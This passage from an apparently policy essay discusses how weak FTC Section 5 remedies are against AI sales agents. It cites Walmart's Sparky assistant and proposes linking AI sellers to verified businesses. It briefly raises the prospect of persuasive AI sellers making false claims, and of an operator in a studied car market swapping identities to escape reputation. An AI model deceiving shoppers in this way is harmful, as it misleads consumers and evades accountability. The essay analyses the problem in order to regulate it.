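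Section 5 often falls short of this. For a first violation of Section 5 alone, the FTC generally seeks an order telling the business to stop, and the business risks civil penalties if it breaks the order. A seller that can close and reopen under another name may therefore risk little.

Retailers could gain a lot from a persuasive AI assistant. Walmart's chief executive told investors that shoppers who used the company's assistant, Sparky, spent about 35% more than those who didn't, according to The Capitol Forum's *An Old Fix for a New Kind of Salesman*. But people who planned to buy more may have been more likely to use Sparky, and the figure is not evidence that it made false claims.

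Arbel's *Reputation Failure* (2019) argues that legal institutions can improve the information reputations depend on, as well as deal with the mistakes consumers make when reputation fails. For example, a rule requiring marketplaces to link every AI seller to a verified business would give regulators someone to fine, and would have made it harder for the operator in Karten and colleagues' car market to keep replacing its identities.
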